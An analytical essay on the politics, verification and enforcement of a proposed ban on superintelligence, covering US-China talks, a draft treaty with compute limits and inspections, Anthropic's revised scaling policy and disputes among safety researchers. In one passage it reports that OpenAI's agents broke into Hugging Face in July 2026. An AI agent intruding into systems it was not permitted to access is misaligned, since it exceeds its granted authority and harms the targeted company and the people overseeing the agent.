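A ban with clear terms and wide public support could still fail if nobody could enforce it. Some sceptics say governments would never agree to a ban. Others say inspectors could not verify one, so each country would suspect the others of cheating. The most serious claim is that an attempted ban would make the world more dangerous, either by driving research into secret or by giving an enforcement agency enormous power. Someone who believes only that governments are unwilling today might still sign the 2025 statement in the hope of changing their minds, but someone who expects a ban to do harm has a good reason to refuse.

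### Whether governments would agree

The commenter who complained that Yudkowsky's proposals lack diplomatic detail also says, under Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, that advocates of a ban ignore American politics, and that Yudkowsky hopes to argue so persuasively that the world simply follows his advice. Russia is fighting a major war in Europe, and the commenter believes that China is preparing to invade an American ally, presumably Taiwan. The commenter would have preferred a proposal modelled on New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, or on the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme.

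Rival countries can still reach agreements. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty against superintelligence, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of ballistic missile launchers in 1972 and agreed in 1991 to limits that required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the 2025 statement, says in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that China's president, Xi Jinping, personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

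These agreements demanded less than a ban on superintelligence would. Each superpower kept a large arsenal after 1991, and keeping AI away from nuclear launch systems required little sacrifice. A ban on superintelligence would require each country to give up an advantage it hopes to gain over the other. The Iran deal is also a discouraging example, because the United States abandoned it in 2018, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025.

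The commenter also says that few people concerned about AI have seriously attempted politics. The most serious effort the commenter saw came in early 2022, when a representative of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried described a plan to spend enough on congressional campaigns that AI safety advocates could dictate federal policy. Another participant, who was involved in political work at the time, called this account a caricature and blamed the lack of political work between 2022 and 2024 on the collapse of Bankman-Fried's business. If so, that lack of work is little evidence of whether a determined campaign could succeed.

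Events in 2026 have mostly supported the commenter's pessimism about the United States. On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He apparently meant AI in general, since he had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents. His remark is therefore good evidence that he does not want to slow AI down, though only weak evidence of his views on superintelligence as the 2025 statement uses the term.

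The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

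Diplomacy has gone somewhat better. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments agreed in late September to hold talks, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government called them the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned a ban.

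In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

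Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to their treaty that begins with similar steps. The United States and China would first share information and open secure channels, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The dialogue fits the beginning of that path, but two countries can exchange warnings for decades without giving anything up. Hotlines are useful even to governments that intend to keep competing, because they reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

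Scher and colleagues concede in their paper that the political will for a treaty does not exist yet, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. Trump's record is some evidence against this, because he has resisted stronger oversight even though the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have called for it. A later president might be more receptive, or a serious accident might change opinion in both countries. Governments would not agree to a ban now, but that could change quickly.

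### The precedents

Supporters of a ban often reply that people have held back from dangerous technologies before. Their main examples are the limits biologists placed on recombinant DNA research (combining genes from different organisms) in the 1970s, the bans on human cloning, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. How strongly each example supports their case depends on what people gave up, how easily others could have detected cheating, and whether cheating offered a military advantage.

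| | Cost of holding back | Detecting a breach | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1975 | Low, since most research could continue | Difficult in a small laboratory | Possible, through biological weapons |
| Bans on human cloning | Low, since few people want a clone | Difficult before a birth, easier afterwards | Very little for decades |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | High for a country that feels threatened | Often possible, since production needs large facilities | Very high |
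| Ban on superintelligence | Very high if its promoters are right | Easier for large data centres than for research | Potentially very high |

The recombinant DNA case is the best evidence that scientists can restrain themselves without a law. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, researchers in the field agreed on voluntary guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The commenter who cited this case under Tegmark's post conceded that moral pressure might not be enough for superintelligence.

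Biologists gave up little at Asilomar, because the guidelines left most of their field open. A frontier lab that stopped pursuing superintelligence would abandon its stated goal and perhaps its main attraction to investors, while its competitors carried on. Every lab capable of building superintelligence would also have to join in the voluntary restraint. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that companies would keep to voluntary limits when billions of dollars are at stake.

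Governments' restraint on human cloning does not show what they would do about a technology that might bring military superiority within months, because they have had little reason to cheat on cloning. A government could in theory raise thousands of copies of a brilliant scientist, but each copy would take about twenty years to grow up and might prefer another career. The cloning bans do show that many countries can prohibit something through their own laws, without a world authority to enforce them.

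Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because countries badly want them and most have still not built them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it and built its own. If each new nuclear power adds to the danger without ending the world, a treaty can be worthwhile despite four failures. The signers who fear extinction cannot accept even one failure with superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues want a stricter agreement than the nuclear one.

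The nuclear treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while other countries agreed to abstain. A superintelligence ban would have to bind the countries leading in AI, though they would be giving up something they do not yet have. Scher and colleagues cite the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for acting early. That treaty prohibits using or transferring the weapons, but not testing them.

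### What inspectors would check

Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as an example of what the prohibition in the 2025 statement could look like in practice. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published the paper in the proceedings of its 2026 conference. The treaty's two main limits would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and forbid runs above 10²⁴.

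To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the government has declared. The H100 is an Nvidia chip designed for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to locate and consolidate these clusters, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but inspectors would monitor how they were used.

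The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. Running at half their maximum speed with low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could therefore train modest models but could not practically break the main prohibition.

A developer planning a training run between the two limits would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, after checking that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. A technical agency could monitor the run and halt it if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the upper limit.

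The draft has a separate rule for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released many of them for anyone to download. Inspectors could not recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep using them but forbids training them further with more than 10²³ operations. The limit is meant to stop anyone using an old model as a shortcut to a much stronger one.

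Countries would look for violations using satellites, their intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the treaty's Executive Council approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council would initially consist of the United States and China.

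When one country accused another of a breach, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the offender surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that had not joined the treaty could also face such attacks. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

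The plan is most convincing for very large data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect great difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Frontier labs train near the top of this range, so a country probably could not copy their current methods in secret for long.

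Research is much harder to inspect than chips. The amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a level that now takes 10²⁴ operations to reach would take about 3.7 × 10²², which 16 H100s could perform in roughly four weeks. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, but a few people with ordinary computers could work on an unfamiliar approach without attracting attention. In 1963 the nuclear powers exempted underground tests from their test ban because they could not reliably detect them. An AI treaty with a similar exemption for undetectable research would become less effective every year as the computation needed for training fell.

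The inspection rules also have a weakness. Council decisions require consensus, so either China or the United States could block a challenge inspection of a site on its own soil. Each country would then have to rely on its own spies and, ultimately, on the threat of force. Scher and colleagues preserve the two countries' independent verification efforts because neither would trust an agency alone.

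Scher and colleagues also say their plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", meaning late 2025. If AI could already do much of the work of improving AI, inspectors would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported that AI does a growing share of their research, so some of the time the plan was meant to save may already be gone. Better monitoring technology would help, and in July 2026 lab employees asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI. Remote controls built into chips could eventually replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues think robust versions are two to five years away.

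The draft is a good answer to the claim that nobody could verify a ban on large training runs. It is only a partial answer to the same claim about a ban on research, and it cannot make governments willing to sign.

### Centralised power

Ball, the policy writer who opposed the 2025 statement, argues that people would like it much less if they saw the institutions needed to enforce a ban. In Mowshowitz's account of Ball's argument, a ban without global coordination would fail because somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. An effective ban would therefore need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Ball considers such an organisation worse than the problem it is supposed to solve.

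Ball has a strong case that a ban must eventually cover the whole world, and Scher and colleagues agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint pause by the two countries might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Mowshowitz replies that Ball offers only two choices, building superintelligence as soon as possible or accepting a global authority, and that people may reject the first before finding a third. This is a fair defence of signing a statement of opinion, but it is less helpful to someone who thinks that any effective ban will lead to the authority Ball describes. Mowshowitz also mentions that Ball would rather work on practical, incremental improvements. Mowshowitz welcomes that work but does not expect it to be enough.

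A commentator whom Mowshowitz calls Simeon disputes Ball's second step. He says that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and that much more safety is possible with much less centralisation than Ball assumes. National drug regulators are one example. If one country approves a harmful medicine, people elsewhere are still largely protected by their own regulators.

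If superintelligence could kill everyone, one country's mistake would make every other country's precautions useless, and national bans would fail unless somebody could force every country to comply. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against the signers who most fear superintelligence. Someone who expects less extreme dangers could accept national laws with some gaps, as the world does with cloning.

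The draft treaty shows what a compromise might look like. The council could dismiss the director of the treaty's technical agency, and the director's emergency changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Either the United States or China could veto the agency's decisions. The agency would be far from a world government, and its power over those two countries would be limited.

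Other countries would have less protection. The United States and China would control the rules, decide whether to admit anyone else to the council, and keep AI chips from countries that refused to join. Either could attack a foreign data centre and face a review only afterwards, in a council where it held a veto. To India or Brazil, Ball's phrase "unchecked power" would reasonably describe this arrangement.

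Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company would probably control the most powerful technology. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its developers can control it. If it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance long before the treaty prevented anything. If developers cannot control superintelligence, the main reason for the treaty is to prevent extinction, and concentrated human power is a smaller worry.

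### Secrecy with and without a ban

The OpenAI employee who declined to sign gave secrecy as one of his reasons. He wrote that transparency will be key to AI going well, and he believes any prohibition would probably lead companies or nations to develop AI in secret, which he said would be "terrible for safety". A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter similarly predicted that a ban would suppress only visible AI work, until secret American military projects or open Chinese ones showed that it had failed.

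A private company would struggle to hide a frontier project, which would need a huge data centre, a lot of electricity and hundreds of skilled people, any of whom could report it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. That would deter most managers, but it would also give those who had already broken the law a strong reason to hide what they had done.

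Governments could hide a project more easily, because they can classify the work and put the data centre on a military base. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran a large secret weapons programme that violated it. The convention had no inspections, so this case supports the employee's fear more strongly for a ban without inspections than for a ban with them. The 2025 statement does not mention inspections, so anyone deciding whether to sign had to guess whether the resulting ban might include them.

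Even a ban with inspectors would increase some kinds of secrecy. Scher and colleagues would require developers to disclose their code and data to officials, who would have to keep most of it confidential. They also suggest that governments start by restricting the publication and funding of AI research. Their precedents include the American law that makes some nuclear research secret as soon as it is done. Independent safety researchers might learn less about new training methods than they do now, even though inspectors would learn much more.

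Even without a ban, the labs are not fully open today. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers by another unreleased model. Outsiders could not freely test either model and depended on OpenAI for most of what they knew about them. The models were still not secret in the sense the employee feared, because outsiders knew they existed.

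This weakens his objection, because a ban would not replace an open system with a closed one. Still, labs currently have good reasons to advertise their progress, since they want customers, investors and talented staff. OpenAI can announce a date for an automated AI researcher because building one is legal. Under a ban, the same announcement might be evidence in a prosecution. Critics would lose a useful source of warnings unless inspectors found out as much as companies now choose to reveal.

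Governments could reduce secrecy without waiting for a ban. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov. A lab that never intends to release a model might have no reason to use it. A law requiring labs to report their strongest internal models would address part of the employee's concern and give future inspectors the records they would need to enforce a ban.

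## Safety work during the race, and the fear of splitting the field

Researchers who expect governments to reject a ban still have to decide what to do while companies race to build superintelligence. One commenter under Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* would seek ambitious global coordination, invest in safety in case the world rushes ahead anyway, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. The commenter was annoyed that Tegmark and others did not seem to understand this position.

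*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, which appeared on LessWrong the same week, names two kinds of work. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later, and Plan 2 is to make its arrival go well even if the race never stops. The writer had spent more than three years on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and was moving to Plan 1 because too little time remained.

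The writer still considers the plans compatible. Far more money seems to go into Plan 2, so even someone who places more hope in Plan 2 could do more good by working on Plan 1. A commenter added that the choice should depend more on which work is neglected than on which plan is more likely to succeed. By the same reasoning, if nobody were preparing for the race to continue, even someone pessimistic about Plan 2 should want that work to start.

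Some safety researchers at frontier labs see little point in campaigning for a ban. In September, a month before the statement's launch, *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025) urged lab employees who privately preferred a ban to say so. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that a ban might be nice in theory but was not "remotely politically tractable", and that governments would probably implement it badly. If he campaigned for any policy, he said, he would choose one that was more likely to happen. He also doubted that alignment was too hard for any plan based on current methods to work. Nanda was answering a general request to support a ban, so his reply does not show that he declined to sign the 2025 statement.

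### The beliefs behind Plan 2

A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* who works mainly on international coordination listed beliefs that lead sincere people to Plan 2. The commenter intuitively leaned towards at least some of these beliefs but was no more than about 75% confident in any of them.

Several of the reasons for not signing concern how hard alignment is. Some researchers think that today's models, including Anthropic's Claude, already understand fairly well what it means to accept correction from people. They think labs could train for this directly and stop adding capabilities before it broke down. Some also doubt that an AI would improve itself so quickly that one bad training run would leave no chance to recover. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from their failures. Signers who expect the first serious mistake to kill everyone disagree with this, and rewording the statement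 would not settle the disagreement.

Other beliefs make failure seem less terrible. An AI that cared about people only slightly might leave them the solar system, because it would give up very little by doing so. Even if AI replaced humanity, it might have moral value of its own. A researcher who found these ideas plausible would have less reason to stop the race, though the second would probably not console most of the public.

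The commenter also mentions the belief that leaders will not agree to a serious pause until they have seen something frightening. Someone who believes this might want a careful lab to reach dangerous capabilities first, demonstrate them to world leaders, and then use its lead over competitors to slow down. That lead would have to last long enough for the lab to persuade the American and Chinese governments and help them negotiate. If the United States as a whole leads China by only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a single lab with American rivals would probably have even less time.

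Some evidence suggests that demonstrations change minds faster than warnings do. Commenters on the post by Bagiński and Buteau discussed why Washington began to take AI seriously after ChatGPT's release. One, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, took this as proof that quiet influence achieves little compared with a sudden change in what people can say openly. Another replied that the change came from a product anyone could try, which suggests that officials respond more to evidence than to a few brave statements. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter predicted that the public, tired of twenty years of alarms, would ignore this one until AI caused a real catastrophe.

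In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If any event so far counts as an alarming demonstration, this one does. Two months later Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. One incident in which nobody died is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a worse one, but it should make supporters of Plan 2 less confident that governments will act once they see the danger.

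The last group of beliefs is about the pause itself. The commenter notes that a longer pause would be more likely to become unstable, and that the institutions needed to run it might stifle innovation and make it harder to reach sensible decisions about AI. *We're not ready*, an older post about calls for a pause, describes how a pause could become unstable. Governments might ban large training runs but allow better algorithms and more chips, or some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. When the restrictions ended or somebody found a way around them, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused.

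During a three-year ban on large training runs, the computation needed for a given ability might keep falling threefold each year. If it did, a lab that resumed training with its old chips could do as much as if it had 27 times as many. Research would probably slow without large experiments, so 27 is likely too high, but new chips would raise the figure. An OpenAI employee who replied to Bagiński and Buteau gave this build-up as one reason to oppose a pause, along with the benefits people would lose in the meantime, but would "happily support" a preemptive ban on dangerous superintelligence.

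This is a good argument against a pause with gaps. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to close these gaps, but only by requiring inspectors to police research. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion was about 70% confident that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be better than the current course, but was much more pessimistic about one that did not cover hardware and algorithms.

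*Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that opponents of Plan 1 should ask whether an international halt would be worse than what will probably happen without one. It is easy to compare a halt instead with an outcome better than either, such as governments cooperating later with the help of smarter AI, or the United States using its entire lead to work on safety. A researcher who thinks an agreement has a 2% chance may reasonably work on something else, but the low chance is not evidence that the agreement would be harmful.

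### Anthropic and the problem of stopping alone

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy for deciding when its models were too dangerous to develop further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what its competitors did. A later version of the policy was in force when the 2025 statement appeared, so the lab most associated with safety was formally committed to pausing alone if necessary.

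Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

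Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. The American government had become more concerned with competitiveness than with safety. And some of the strictest protections, such as security against the world's most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

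Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's shorter explanation, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and asked how far the company had broken its word. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

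A company that profits from continuing has an interest in believing that stopping would make the world less safe, but the argument could still be correct. It is strongest when competitors are close behind and the company's safety research would otherwise not happen, and weakest when the company's own progress makes its competitors speed up. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* accuses Anthropic of causing this, and holds its chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly responsible for the race that the company cites in its defence.

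Even if Anthropic is right, its reasoning applies only to a company stopping alone. The 2025 statement calls for a general prohibition, which would stop its competitors too. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, and it has promised to follow some of its industry recommendations if it is confident that the others are doing the same. Under those recommendations, developers would have to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. The recommendations don't include a ban on superintelligence, so Anthropic could consistently support them and reject the statement, but it couldn't reject the statement on the ground that a responsible company shouldn't stop alone.

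### Signing while preparing for a race

*Regardless of X, you can still just sign* argues to people on Plan 2 that they can sign and keep trying to make superintelligence safe. The post includes a draft comment for someone who would regard never building superintelligence as an immense tragedy but would prefer to pause until people could build it safely.

A signer employed by a frontier lab may seem hypocritical, since they would be helping to build what the statement would prohibit. Bagiński and Buteau compare this position to that of the United States during the Cold War. The country did not cut its nuclear arsenal alone and was willing to build more warheads, but it made clear that it wanted an agreement binding both sides. They suggest that a lab employee could similarly promise to compete hard until the outside world stops everyone, and to support such a stop in the meantime.

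They also use the stag hunt, an example from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 10, a rabbit is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If the other hunter cooperates with probability *p*, going for the stag is worth 10*p* on average, which is more than the rabbit whenever *p* is above 30%. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag may still chase rabbits because each thinks the other will. A public promise can change the outcome by raising *p*, and the signers hope a list of names will do this.

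The Anthropic employee who favoured a worldwide moratorium works on making Anthropic's models more capable. The employee considers the resulting acceleration a harm, but thinks the work is probably good overall because it gives Anthropic more influence. If large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way, the employee would probably quit. But the employee believes that Anthropic is playing against "defect-bot", a program that defects whatever the other player does. Against such an opponent, *p* is zero regardless of any promise.

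Whether people on Plan 2 should sign therefore depends partly on what their counterparts elsewhere would do, which nobody can know if everyone stays silent. Signatures would give some evidence of this without requiring anyone to resign or slow down. The employee was already willing to state this preference on a public forum, but not to campaign for a moratorium in 2025. They hoped to prepare for a push once an accident or a change in public opinion made success more likely.

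Nanda offers a better reason for someone on Plan 2 not to sign. He suggests that people who consider a ban the most important goal have little reason to work in a lab, while those who prefer gradual improvements may be unwise to do anything that reduces their influence there. Their choice then depends on how much influence they would lose and on any risk to their careers. Someone working on Plan 2 outside the labs has much less to lose by signing.

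Staying silent also has a drawback. Another commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* points out that a researcher who works only on Plan 2 appears to be telling the public that the risk is manageable. Companies that want to keep racing can point to the safety experts doing technical work and ask why they aren't demanding a halt. A safety researcher could correct that impression by signing, without changing jobs.

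### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark saw the statement as a way to make people's positions visible. He describes two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* and defines Camp A by the slogan "Race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically say that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. Members of Camp B say "Don't race to superintelligence", usually because they fear tyranny, loss of control or extinction. Tegmark adds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B favours binding standards like those for medicines.

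He wrote that most people, including senior decision-makers, did not know about this disagreement and thought only in terms of being for or against AI. A key goal of the statement was to make them aware of it. Several commenters agreed that the distinction mattered but disliked how he drew it. One feared that naming two groups would make them more real, when the community should be helping people hold more nuanced views. Another thought it was sometimes right to encourage factions, but bad form to do so on LessWrong without acknowledging the damage to the forum's shared habits of reasoning.

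The labels also leave people out. One commenter proposed a group for people who are deeply uncertain whether anyone can stop the race or make superintelligence safe during it, and who therefore want both efforts to have enough resources. A second commenter called this group "fake", saying that almost nobody who claims this position acts on it, and that people who say they oppose racing mostly support it. A third objected that even if many are insincere, it is wrong to act as if nobody holds the position.

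At least one commenter in the discussion seems to hold this position, working on alignment as a last line of defence in case the race cannot be stopped, while supporting attempts to stop it. This person used to want to build superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but gave that up on realising how hard alignment was. Tegmark's description of Camp A would fit this person's past views much better than their present ones. It would also be a better fit for another commenter, who wants to keep pushing for superintelligence but spend a larger share of the money on safety.

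Users of the Effective Altruism Forum also held more than two positions in a small poll. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and its donors fund much AI safety work. Of 39 votes, 13% were for never building artificial general intelligence, 26% for some form of pause now, 21% for a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred, and 31% for other regulation. Another 5% were neutral, and 5%, or about two voters, wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab. About twenty voters chose a conditional pause or other regulation, neither of which fits easily into Tegmark's camps.

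The poll had only 39 voters, who chose to take part, so they cannot represent the movement. A critic who believed that most of the movement's money and influence supported racing replied that the poll had reached no large donors. That objection is fair if the question is where the funding goes. But even a poor sample is enough to show that some people concerned about AI do not fit neatly into one of two camps.

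*Plan 1 and Plan 2* warns that Tegmark's question might turn support for an international halt into a mark of group loyalty, although many optimists about alignment have good reasons to want one. It describes people driven by status who have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. Researchers who sincerely work on Plan 2 share workplaces and friends with them, gradually absorb their opinions, and become more reluctant to support Plan 1, so if somebody asks which side they are on, they may choose their colleagues.

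Nobody has measured how often this happens. The writer admits that the types are a spectrum, and commenters disagreed about how many sincere members of the second type exist. One commenter had talked to a few who seemed sincere and understood the pessimists' arguments but found some of those arguments unconvincing. Still, a researcher might plausibly hesitate to sign a text if its main promoter described signing as leaving the camp that everyone in their office belonged to.

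The campaign's language may have had a similar effect. The day after signing, one signer noticed the line "Let's take our future back from Big Tech" in an announcement email. The signer thought it might alienate undecided employees of large technology companies, who could dislike that kind of populism even if they agreed with the statement. This is a guess about other people, and nobody who declined to sign has publicly given the slogan as a reason. But the slogan cannot have helped the campaign recruit these employees, whose signatures would have carried unusual weight.

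Supporters of the division reply that it already exists and that hiding it is dangerous. One commenter called the old AI safety community a "conflationary alliance", in which people used the same words for incompatible aims. Some want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and others do not. If building it would kill everyone, the first group has to say plainly that the second group's plan is fatal, even if that is impolite. The commenter did not think members of Camp A were immoral merely for holding their position.

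The reply is convincing about people who would continue towards superintelligence even if every competitor agreed to stop. It is much less convincing about people who continue only because they expect no agreement. The two groups' daily work may look identical, but members of the second could sign the statement without changing their minds about anything. Tegmark made signing harder by presenting the signatures as a test of which camp people belonged to. A researcher who supported a general halt but rejected his account of the field now had to consider whether signing would seem to endorse that account. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* points out that such a person can sign anyway and explain in the comment box, but readers are more likely to see the name than the explanation.

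### Whether a signature uses up political capital

Some researchers fear that an early or badly chosen demand will make politicians less willing to listen later. A researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter told Bagiński and Buteau that it now seemed "a bit premature". They thought it might be better to pause after a few more years, when evidence that AI systems pursue the wrong aims would be stronger and AI could do some of the alignment research. A call made too soon could seem like a false alarm and use up support needed for a later pause.

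Mowshowitz regrets having welcomed the pause letter and thinks it also weakened the extinction statement, which he considered much better. He says opponents used the letter for years "as a club" against everyone worried about AI. If he is right, a bad letter can damage the whole field's reputation, and researchers cannot fully protect themselves by declining to sign.

The institute describes the letter's effect differently. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that it had "sparked a global debate" and made headlines around the world. Aguirre was assessing his own organisation's work, and Mowshowitz was giving his impression of years of online argument, so neither account is a neutral measure of its effect. Both may be right, because a letter can draw attention to a danger and also give opponents an easy target.

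The pause letter was especially easy to criticize because its signers asked for an immediate halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers soon trained such systems, and no catastrophe followed. The 2025 statement does not expose its signers to the same embarrassment. Even if superintelligence takes twenty years to arrive, they will not have been wrong to oppose building it before it is safe. But Krishnan, the White House adviser, still called it a "Stop AI" letter, so narrower wording offers only limited protection against opponents who want to treat every such text as a call to stop all AI development.

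A co-author of *Safety researchers should take a public stance* answered the researcher's worry by arguing that experts can say at any time that a coordinated halt would be better than the race, even if they have no special skill at choosing the moment for a pause. Politicians can judge for themselves whether a proposal is premature. The author cited the extinction statement, which still helps persuade policymakers that fear of extinction is not a fringe concern. According to the author, some politicians who learn of that fear then ask whether the experts actually support stopping, which the extinction statement does not address.

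Campaigners for a ban also deny that researchers save political capital by staying silent. They argue that other people will speak out whether or not a cautious researcher joins them, and that opponents can dismiss the idea as fringe if too few experts do. Even after a disaster, governments would need to know which responses experts supported, and campaigners would have little time to find out. Speaking out can also increase a researcher's credibility if the warning later proves correct. But this last argument supports giving warnings that are likely to hold up, and it gives researchers no reason to sign a text they consider wrong.

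Ball, the policy writer who opposed the statement, has also warned about negative polarisation, in which people reject a cause because they dislike its supporters. Mowshowitz called the warning a public service, but he did not accept that people should therefore keep quiet and work only on small improvements, because that would let anyone who threatened to politicise the subject decide what others could say about it.

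His own choices show how someone can support a statement of aims without demanding action. He signed the 2025 statement in October, but in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* he wrote that until the Hugging Face hack the following July he would still have opposed forcing labs to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. During those nine months he favoured moving more resources into alignment and safety, much the same work that people on Plan 2 do.

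## Researchers who shared the aim but would not sign

Some researchers thought a ban on superintelligence was desirable but still refused to sign a statement supporting one. Bagiński and Buteau, who had urged lab employees to speak up for a ban, met such researchers in 2025. They were privately circulating a short statement among technical safety researchers, most of whom worked outside frontier labs. They published the reasons for refusing on LessWrong, with a reply to each. They did not name the researchers or report how many gave each reason. Because they were campaigning for the statement, they may also have stated the objections less strongly than the researchers would have.

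### The text they refused

Bagiński and Buteau did not print the statement, but they said it roughly expressed Lucius Bushnaq's view. Bushnaq had commented under *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that he supported "some form of global ban or pause" on AI at or above human level. He called the way companies now develop AI insane and said it would probably end with a superintelligence that kills everyone.

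Some evidence suggests that the researchers saw the 2025 statement or a forerunner of it. In the discussion of the objections, a commenter who appears to be Buteau mentioned secretly circulating the Future of Life Institute's text for some time. A follow-up after the October launch also mentioned months of secret circulation.

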